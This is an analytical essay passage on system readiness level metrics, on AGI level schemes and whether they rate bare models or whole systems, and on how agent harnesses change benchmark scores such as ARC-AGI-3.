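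Satisfied customers are some evidence that the method is useful. To calculate an SRL, a team has to map its system, list the links and discuss how mature each one is, and it may well discover problems on the way. But it would be just as likely to discover them if it stopped there and filled in Kujawski's table instead of calculating the SRL. The customers' experience would support the formula only if the formula had led them to better decisions than the ratings alone.

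Other researchers tried to make the mathematics more rigorous. *A System Engineering Approach to Mathematical Properties of System Readiness Level*, a thesis from George Washington University, warns that measures without mathematical rigour can produce misleading results. *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) sets out four properties that an SRL formula should have and discusses matrix algebra and tropical algebra. One common form of tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the minimum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Such a formula can make the weakest combination of technology and link determine the result, which addresses the problem of hidden failures. But it still adds a TRL to an IRL, and adding ranks needs the same justification as multiplying them. For example, a technology at TRL 6 with a link at IRL 1 would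 get the same total as one at TRL 1 with a link at IRL 6.

Tan, Ramirez-Marquez and Sauser (2011) addressed the subjectivity of the ratings in *A probabilistic approach to system maturity assessment*. If assessors are unsure whether a technology is at TRL 6 or 7, they can give each level a probability and calculate a range of possible SRLs. *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach for System Readiness Level Estimation* applies repeated random sampling to the same index. The slides by Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez include a simulation for a system with six technologies, in which the middle 90% of results lie between 0.478 and 0.537. When assessors disagree, a range like this is more informative than a single figure because it shows a manager how much the SRL would vary with the ratings. However, the simulation applies the same formula every time, so it cannot test whether the formula is sound.

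The most detailed attempt to repair the SRL came from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, Ross (2016) accepted Kujawski's point that one mature component can mask an immature one. He also objected that the Stevens index has five unequal ranges without verbal definitions like those of the TRLs, and agreed with earlier critics that the IRL definitions suit information technology best. He wanted an SRL that runs from 1 to 9, as the TRL does, and never exceeds the TRL.

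Ross also added the *manufacturing readiness level* (MRL), a ten-step rating of how close a technology is to routine production. In his version, a technology's SRL is its TRL multiplied by two factors, one for its MRL and one for the average IRL of its links. Each factor is the current level divided by the level Ross expects at that stage of funding. For applied research, he expects an MRL of 3 and IRLs of 2. A technology at TRL 3 with an MRL of 2 and links at IRL 1 and 2 therefore has an SRL of 3 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 1.5. The gap between 1.5 and 3 suggests that the project should spend money on manufacturing and interfaces before developing the technology further.

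This removes one of the oddities that Kujawski found, because a technology's score no longer includes its neighbours' TRLs. The rule that the SRL should never exceed the TRL can still be broken, however. In Ross's example of a laser weapon, the thermal and electrical management systems are both at TRL 3 but get SRLs of 3.29 and 3.43, because their links are ahead of schedule. Ross suggests limiting each factor to 1 as a further safeguard, which makes the rule hold.

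Ross's worked examples also contain errors. For a project in operational development, his tables give divisors of 10 for MRLs and 9 for IRLs, but he divides both by 7 and gets an SRL of 6. The divisors in his tables would give about 3.3, which shows how much the result depends on them. In another example, he gives the average of 1.8, 2 and 2 as 1.3, when it is about 1.9. These errors are easy to correct, but the method would still multiply and average ranks. Ross warns that any single number for a complex system loses information and may give a false indication.

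### The record in use

Some defence programmes used the SRL, but it did not become a general requirement. Ross cites a 2009 US Navy guide that used the Stevens formula to assess the Littoral Combat Ship's mission modules, the interchangeable packages of weapons, sensors and vehicles that equip the ship for different tasks. Kujawski wrote that by 2013 several major defence acquisition programmes had introduced the SRL without adequate scrutiny of its realism or mathematics. Ross wrote in 2016 that DoD had not yet formally implemented integration and system readiness across the department.

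Contractors still offer the method under the name "system readiness assessment". *Systems Readiness*, a page by the US defence contractor SAIC, describes a customer who feared an integration failure in front of partners and welcomed the assurance the assessment gave. SAIC is describing its own service, and it gives no figures to support the anecdote. It lists related publications, including Austin and York's *System Readiness Assessment (SRA) a Vade Mecum* (2016) and a 2017 conference paper by York and colleagues on using Bayesian networks (models of how probabilities depend on one another) to validate readiness assessments.

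Subsea oil and gas engineering has its own variant. The American Petroleum Institute's TRL scale runs from 0 to 7, and the subsea IRL and SRL scales have the same eight steps. Engineers multiply each component's TRL by the average IRL of its links and combine the results with a root mean square. This is never lower than a plain average of the same numbers, so it gives slightly less weight to a component that lags behind. Averaging is somewhat easier to justify here, because the components of a subsea project move along a common schedule and tend to stay within a level or so of one another. In a hypothetical example of the method, every rating is 4 or 5 and the system comes out at 4.57, so an average would obscure little. For an assembly inside the larger system, however, subsea practice is to use the lowest TRL among its parts, on the grounds that the least ready part limits the whole assembly.

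The SRL is in use, but its predictive value has not been established. No published study seems to have compared the SRLs of a group of projects during development with the cost overruns, delays or failures that followed. The Stevens researchers knew they needed such evidence. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez listed case studies of new, failed and completed projects as future work, and the 2009 report acknowledges that the metrics had been developed faster than they had been validated in the field. The report also says the IRL and SRL save money because they identify factors behind past failures, but it gives no measured savings. The TRL has more evidence behind it, since GAO compared TRL ratings with how programmes turned out.

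A convincing test would use ratings that assessors had recorded at the same milestone in many projects, before anyone knew the results. It would also have to compare the SRL with the lowest TRL and IRL in each project. If the two minimums predicted trouble just as well, programmes would have no reason to do the matrix calculation.

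## Do AGI level schemes rate models or systems?

To calculate an SRL, assessors first rate a system's parts and the links between them. The designers of AGI level schemes skip that step and give the whole AI a level or a score out of 100. A common complaint is that these schemes rate bare models and ignore the tools, memory and control software (the harness) that people use with them. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the designers say they are rating, whether it may use tools and outside memory during the test, and who chooses the harness.

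### Google DeepMind's grid

The best-known scheme, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*), sorts AI by performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The table below gives the levels and some of their examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
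|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
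| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so those for English writing exclude anyone who is not fluent in English. To earn a general level, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. These include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help, but not physical ones. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging overall.

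These placements are out of date. The revised version of the paper renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but lists no general AI from after 2023. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, still has frontier language models at Emerging in its DeepMind entry. Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and did not propose a benchmark, so there is no original test to rerun on today's models. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them an AI must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%.

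### Models, products and machines in one table

The paper's abstract describes a framework for classifying AGI "models and their precursors", but its principles and definitions mostly refer to "systems". The examples at level 1 don't show which of the two it rates, because they include both. ChatGPT and Bard were chat products that combined a model with instructions, conversation history and safeguards, while Llama 2 was a family of models whose weights people could download and build into their own software.

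Mixing models and products did little harm in 2023, because a harness of that time probably could not have raised Llama 2 to the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It would matter much more for a model close to the next level, since a product built on it might reach that level even if the bare model did not.

Many of the examples in the narrow column are systems. Siri is a complete voice assistant, and Deep Blue was a chess computer with purpose-built hardware. Morris and colleagues also expect a fully self-driving vehicle to count as narrow AI at level 4 or 5, and such a vehicle needs sensors, brakes and a lot of conventional software. Their advice on publishing the levels gives more support to the complaint about bare models. They want developers to report an AI's mixture of levels in documents such as model cards, which describe a particular model. A company that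 did this would attach the levels to the model's name, whatever software the testers had used with it.

### Potential, deployment and autonomy

One of the paper's six principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, an AI qualifies for a level once it has demonstrated the required tasks at the required standard, even if nobody has released it. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing human labour. They would ask only whether an AI could do the work, because if a definition required it to have replaced a certain share of workers, the AI's level would also depend on laws, social attitudes and safety decisions.

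A technology reaches TRL 9 only after it has worked in real missions, whereas an AI could reach the top of the DeepMind grid without ever being deployed.

The principle concerns release and leaves open whether a model should be rated alone or with added tools and memory. A developer could give a model a browser, a code runner and a month of saved notes, test the combination in a closed laboratory, and report the result as potential. The developer could also test the model alone. Both tests would satisfy the principle, but they might well produce different levels.

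Another of the six principles, however, is that benchmarks should be "ecologically valid", with realistic tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues add that such benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. They recognise that the two can differ, and mention DALL-E 2, an image generator whose users struggled to write good prompts. A tester trying to measure potential would look for the best harness available, while one trying to approximate deployment would choose a harness that ordinary users have. The paper gives no rule for choosing between these approaches.

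Part of what a harness does belongs on a separate scale in the same paper. It has six levels of autonomy, based on the role people give the AI:

| Autonomy level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts of it |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals |
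| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does parts of the task |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously |

Greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels, as the researchers put it, but designers may still choose a lower level because of the risks. Two companies could therefore offer the same model at different autonomy levels, one as a consultant that summarises documents on request and the other as a collaborator. A harness that requires a person to approve every command affects the autonomy level. But a search tool or a better way of storing notes may greatly improve the AI's work without changing its role. Only the performance level can record that improvement, so the rating depends on the rules about tools.

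Morris and colleagues raise the question of tools only for the people an AI is compared with. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since many people now drive with them. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of human tools to be made task by task, and they do not settle which tools the AI itself may use.

An AI's level can depend heavily on whether a scheme rates the model alone or the model with its harness. A language model that often gets long multiplications wrong might rank as Emerging on that task. If its harness passes the numbers to a calculator, the combination will outperform every human, even though calculator software alone is at level 0. A similar problem arises in rating the ability to learn new skills, because whether an AI can use on Tuesday what it learned on Monday depends mostly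 on what its harness saves.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has more explicit rules on tools. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

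| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The rules for some tests come close to requiring a bare model. Graders switch off external tools in the tests of common sense, arithmetic and working memory for text, so an AI has to divide 15,267 by 721 without a calculator and reverse a list of numbers without running code. They switch search on for current affairs, which makes sense because fixed weights cannot contain the latest news. Many of the other tests have a note on whether the AI receives text, images or sound, but no rule about tools.

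Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory most strictly. The ten points for long-term storage are for tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the ending of a story from the day before. A simple harness could do some of these tasks with saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long prompts in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness, and they say the same of retrieving text from outside sources. If they accepted such workarounds in full, GPT-5's total could rise from 57 to as much as 67 with no change to its weights. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights in response to experience, so they do not require the weights to stay fixed.

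The results table is headed "Model", but the GPT-5 tested seems to have been a product, since it answered in "Auto" mode, a ChatGPT setting in which software chooses between a quick reply and longer reasoning. GPT-5 also gets 2 points for generating pictures or video, 4 for transcribing speech and 2 for its voice. The GPT-5 model that OpenAI offered to developers accepted text and images and returned only text, so those 8 points presumably reflect other models that ChatGPT could call on.

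GPT-4 scores zero on all three of these abilities. Yet by the end of 2023, people using GPT-4 in ChatGPT could talk to it aloud and ask it for pictures. The graders appear to have treated GPT-4 as a text-only model and GPT-5 as a product with several models inside. If so, some of the 30-point rise between them comes from a change in what the graders rated. Most of the rise has other sources, including a combined gain of 13 points in mathematics and reasoning.

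Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a particular harness. They describe their definition as a collection of tasks, not a fixed dataset, and invite anyone to grade an AI by hand with the best tests available. Different people may then publish different scores for the same AI, and readers can decide whose judgement they find reasonable. They also warn that the total score can mislead, much as an average SRL can, because an AI with 90 points could still have no long-term memory. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

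### A scale that counts tools

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates agents, so the complaint about bare models clearly does not apply to it. The agent receives a task, a budget and an environment whose interfaces may change, and evaluators score a log of its actions. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Its levels run from AAI-0, for fixed scripts, to AAI-4, for full AGI, and AAI-5, for superintelligence.

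To reach AAI-1, an agent must use at least three tools with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions shift slightly, which rules out a bare model. Chojecki labels this level "AutoGPT-class", after a 2023 harness that ran a language model in a loop. The higher levels also require more than weights alone can provide. At AAI-2, the agent must keep at least 80% of its performance for seven days while software and interfaces change, with no human repairs. At AAI-3, it must remember a project for at least 30 days. It must also find and install a new family of tools, and the resulting improvement must disappear when evaluators remove the tools.

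Tools affect the rating at every level through one of the scale's ten axes, the "tool economy". Its raw score is

(coverage × success × breadth)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of required tool categories that the agent used, success is how often it completed tasks under changed conditions, and breadth is log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + *n*ₘₐₓ) for *n* categories of tools. Suppose *n*ₘₐₓ is 15, coverage is complete and the success rate is 0.6. An agent with three categories scores 0.67 and one with seven scores 0.77. An engineer who connects four more kinds of tools can therefore raise the score without touching the model, provided that the agent uses them successfully.

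Another axis isolates part of a harness's contribution. Evaluators run the same system with one agent and then with several, keeping the tasks, tools and total budget the same. If one agent scores 0.6 and the best team scores 0.7, the team has gained a quarter of the possible improvement. Chojecki then subtracts a penalty for teams that get stuck or communicate too much. The scale also tests recall after one day and after seven, with and without tools, which would let a reader see how much of an agent's memory depends on the software around its model.

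The agent's builder chooses the harness, within limits that the test suite sets. Each group of tasks has its own permitted tools, time limit and computing budget. In a coordination test, the rules can forbid builders from merging several roles into one unrestricted agent.

Chojecki combines the axes in a weighted geometric mean, which falls to zero if any axis is zero. This prevents strong results from hiding a complete failure, as they could in an SRL. But the definition of AAI-1 sets the self-revision axis at zero, so every agent at that level has an overall index of zero, however well it plans or uses tools. Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 agent will eventually reach AAI-5, but the proof assumes that every axis below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. More importantly, the scale is still only a specification. Chojecki illustrates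 the method with made-up results and has not released the test suite or rated any real agent.

### Stages, indicators and profiles

OpenAI's five stages are the least detailed of these schemes. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff a scale running from chatbots to "reasoners", agents, innovators and finally organisations. Chojecki objects that such scales describe progress but do not provide a way to measure it.

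The thing being rated also seems to change as the levels rise. A bare model might qualify as a reasoner if it solved hard enough written problems, but an agent needs a harness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI could therefore move from the second stage to the third by adding tools and a control loop to a model it already had. An AI that does the work of an organisation might consist of many agents, perhaps with different models.

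The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have five levels for each of nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. The physical scales can only apply to machines with sensors and moving parts, but a level on the language scale could describe either a bare model or a product.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) does not try to define AGI, but it shows a simple way to make the unit clear. It describes AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and applies this to AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving vehicle, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also names the configuration of the two language-based examples, "stand-alone chat completion" for ChatGPT and "with tool use" for Claude. Readers are therefore unlikely to apply the profile of Claude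 with tools to the same model without them. A fuller description would also name the tools, but even these short labels remove most of the ambiguity found in the DeepMind table.

### How far the complaint holds

| Scheme | Thing rated | Tools and outside memory | Who chooses the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Called both "models" and "systems"; examples include both | Not settled for the AI | Not stated; there is no benchmark |
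| OpenAI's five stages | A chatbot at first, later agents and organisations | Implied from the third stage | Not stated in the reported stages |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "AI systems", listed by model name | Tools off for some tests, search on for one, many unspecified; workarounds for memory discouraged | Whoever does the grading, within those rules |
| OECD indicators | AI systems, including robots | Sensors and moving parts needed for physical abilities | No single harness could serve all nine abilities |
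| Chojecki | An agent with its harness | Required from AAI-1 upwards | The agent's builder, within the limits of the test suite |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A named configuration | Stated in the name | The researchers, by choosing which configuration to describe |

None of the six schemes consistently rates a bare model. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, but only in the tests with tools switched off, and even there GPT-5 answered through a product setting. Chojecki rates systems, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The DeepMind scheme is the most widely known and the hardest to classify, because a tester could follow all its principles with either a bare model or a fully equipped agent. In 2026, DeepMind researchers argued for rating whole systems.

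A fairer criticism is that most of these schemes leave the harness unspecified. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or "under what conditions of access and effort". The tools and memory available to an AI are conditions of this kind. Two careful evaluators could follow the same scheme and give the same model different levels because only one let it run code.

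The missing details also make it easy to mistake a system's result for a model's. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "Auto" mode in a figure caption, but the abstract, which far more people will read, gives the result as just "GPT-5 at 57%".

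## How much can a harness change what the same model scores?

Changing the harness can move a model's score by dozens of points on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores. Leaving the harness out of a rating therefore does more harm than it would if the difference were only a point or two. Several developers have now run the same models on the benchmark in different harnesses.

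The benchmark has 135 turn-based puzzle games. Players receive no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize has released 25 of the games publicly, but it takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set.

A score depends on how many moves the AI needs as well as on how many levels it finishes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

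(human moves / AI moves)²

Each level's score is the ratio of human moves to AI moves, squared and capped at 1, and later levels carry more weight. If a person needs 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that uses more moves than the human can about triple its score by making 42% fewer moves, without finishing any more levels. Thinking between moves does not count, so a harness that helps a model avoid wasted moves can raise its score considerably.

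### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were tiny, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the reasons in 160 replays and reasoning traces. Both models noticed what individual moves did but failed to derive general rules from them. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and could finish a level without understanding why they had succeeded. ARC Prize treated these as weaknesses of the models.

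The analysis prompted OpenAI to look at its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's poor performance to the official harness. Before each move, the model works out what to do in private reasoning text, which the harness deleted after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost its record of past moves.

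OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. Both settings are standard in its ChatGPT and Codex products. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens (word fragments). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

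The drop in output supports OpenAI's explanation, because a model that remembers its earlier conclusions has less to work out before each move. But OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own model, and the headline result combines the two settings, so it does not show how much each contributed. A smaller difference is that OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. It argues that this hardly matters, since most of the text is game grids in which each character is one token.

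The result also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's diagnosis. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognised that the pieces moved as mirror images but kept returning to Tetris, Pong and other games instead of settling on that idea. A model might well do this if the harness keeps deleting its reasoning. Opus 4.7, by contrast, adopted a wrong theory and stuck to it, which lost memory does not easily explain. It is unknown how much GPT-5.5 would have gained, because OpenAI's published comparison covers only Sol.

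### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal one, and the Provider Adapter retains reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI's July version did.

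| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

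Changing the harness raised the score more than changing the reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, raising the effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points. Switching to the Provider Adapter while keeping the effort at "none" added 61.5 points. Within the adapter, the six scores differed by at most 3.2 points across effort levels. The best score came at high effort, not maximum, so these differences may be due to chance.

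The adapter was also 34% to 60% cheaper at every setting. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster across the public and semi-private games combined. In the Standard harness, runs with less reasoning mostly cost more, probably because a model that plans poorly makes more moves and every move needs another request. Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is hard to explain.

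ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that the people in its human tests had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so these results describe the model and its tools together.

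### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

After the launch, many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had done so itself, later pointed out that the two figures come from different tests. Astra had its reasoning preserved, while Sol ran in the standard harness. Astra's score in that harness was 62.7%, which is the right figure to compare with 7.8% and reduces the difference between the models from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points are the difference between Astra's best Standard run and its best adapter run.

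Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning can't be fairly compared with the 99.9% either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games seem easier, at least for Sol.

Using one harness for every model keeps the software constant, but it may still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it may hold them back more than a model trained differently. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disputed whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked some features. The two models therefore differ by 55 points in that harness, but the gap could be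 larger or smaller in another.

### Claude Opus 5 and the perfect scores

TNW also mentioned that Nvidia had built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The claim comes from a post on Nvidia's technical blog (NVIDIA, 2026) about an agent called AVO (Agentic Variation Operators). AVO can inspect and edit code, run commands and test its own work. It keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor program watches for signs that the agent is stuck and can step in.

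Nvidia's engineers first used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. For ARC-AGI-3, they say they kept the same agent and changed only the task tools and the evaluation method. With Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the starting figure, a verified score of 30.16% on the semi-private games. AVO played the public games, so part of the rise from 30 to 100 may come from easier games. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because it had little time before the release, so 30.16% may not be the model's best score in the standard harness. The harness must still account for much of the 70-point gain, but these scores don't show exactly how much.

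A system called Tycho reached 100% on the public games before AVO did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists Tycho's score at a cost of $2,986, dated 29 July. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game. It can also have a second component write a working simulation of the game, which Tycho checks against what has happened and uses to plan. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a reported score of 99.95 with Opus 5, in a harness that lets the model search its logs and run scripts.

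The most useful figures for isolating the harness come from Agno, another maker of agent software, because it ran Sol on the same public games that OpenAI had used:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran it | Public-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| Agno's harness, "cold" run | Agno | 96.15% |
| Agno's harness, three "warm" runs | Agno | 94.81%, 100%, 100% |

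Agno's labels suggest that a warm run starts with material saved from earlier play. If so, a warm run measures how well the system replays games it has already learned, which is not what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. The cold run is a better comparison, and it scored 83 points higher than the official harness with the same model.

Even in a cold run on public games, a harness's instructions or tools may reflect what its developers learned from studying those games while building it. ARC Prize and Duke University showed this with Opus 4.6, an older model that scored 0.25% in the official harness. A hand-built harness raised its score to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the score was 0% on an unfamiliar game. A perfect public score is therefore weak evidence about new games until someone repeats it on games that the harness's developers have not seen. Astra's 99.9% is stronger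 evidence in this respect, because it comes from the semi-private set and the adapter relies on general memory features.

### Is ARC-AGI-3 typical?

Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton University, was set up to test agents consistently. In 2025 its team reported 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data.

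Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hard version of CORE-Bench in the benchmark's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness. After checking the answers by hand, the researchers found that the automatic grader had rejected correct ones, and they raised the 78% to 95%. The older Opus 4.1 dropped from 51% in the benchmark's harness to 42% in Claude Code. The test has only 45 tasks, so that drop is four tasks and could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Opus 4.5's 36-point gain.

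METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that two commercial harnesses did not do significantly better than the simple ones it usually uses. In early 2026 it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Critics had suspected that METR's own harnesses understated what the models could do.

These results are compatible if the gain depends on what the first harness lacked. METR's harnesses already let a model run commands and see the results of its earlier work, so a commercial product had less to add. ARC Prize's official harness withheld reasoning that OpenAI's models are trained to use, and restoring it made a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is also unusually sensitive to memory. A player who forgets a rule must use moves to find it again, and the squared formula penalises each wasted move heavily. The 36-to-81-point gaps for Astra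 are therefore a poor guide to how much a new harness would help in ordinary coding work.

A better harness does not always save money either. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, the company Poetiq built a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and improved its answers over repeated attempts. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 54% at $30 a task. The best commercial model without such a system, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The higher score cost nearly 14 times as much, though the two results use different models, so the 16-point difference does not measure the harness alone. Poetiq's system used more computing on each task, whereas the Provider Adapter kept Astra from repeating work.

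### Do rankings change?

A different harness can change which of two models scores higher. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 scored nine points above Opus 4.5 in the benchmark's own harness and 36 points below it in Claude Code.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. In the official harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%, and The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI then claimed that Sol, with the two settings switched on, beat Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held for Opus 5, it would score about 51% on the public games, but the ratio may not be the same.

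With the most elaborate harnesses, Opus 5 and Sol have both reached 100% on the public games, so those scores no longer rank one above the other. Agno also ran five other models in its harness, apparently starting them with material saved from Sol's play. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper type of model, scored 88.78% in one run and 96.42% in another. Grok 4.6 scored 89.31%, between the two, so a single run of each could have put either model first. Opus 5 had 59.13%, but it was still playing, so that figure can't be used to rank it.

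Even a modest harness effect could reorder models whose scores are close together. TNW reports that Astra, running in Codex, scores 67 on one index of coding agents, level with two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The leader, Fable 5.1, scores 70, so a better harness that added three points would be enough to tie for first.

### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after training, including better prompts, tools and harnesses. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The models were much weaker than today's, so these figures are only a historical baseline.

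For newer models, the answer depends on how one measures the effect. Sol and Astra were both run at maximum effort, with and without retained reasoning and compaction:

| Model | Without | With | Points gained | Ratio | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 2.9 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 1.6 | 96% |

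The harness raised the stronger model's score by a smaller ratio than the weaker model's, but it added more points and recovered a larger share of the missing points. The comparison is rough, since the games differ and the two harnesses were similar but not identical. It still rules out any simple claim that better models no longer benefit from a better harness. One plausible reason for the larger gain is that a stronger model has more useful conclusions to preserve.

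Astra's own results don't necessarily contradict this, even though the gap was smallest at maximum effort. Its adapter scores were all close to 100%, so the gap had to narrow as the Standard scores rose. Any harness effect will shrink in the same way on a benchmark that models have nearly solved.

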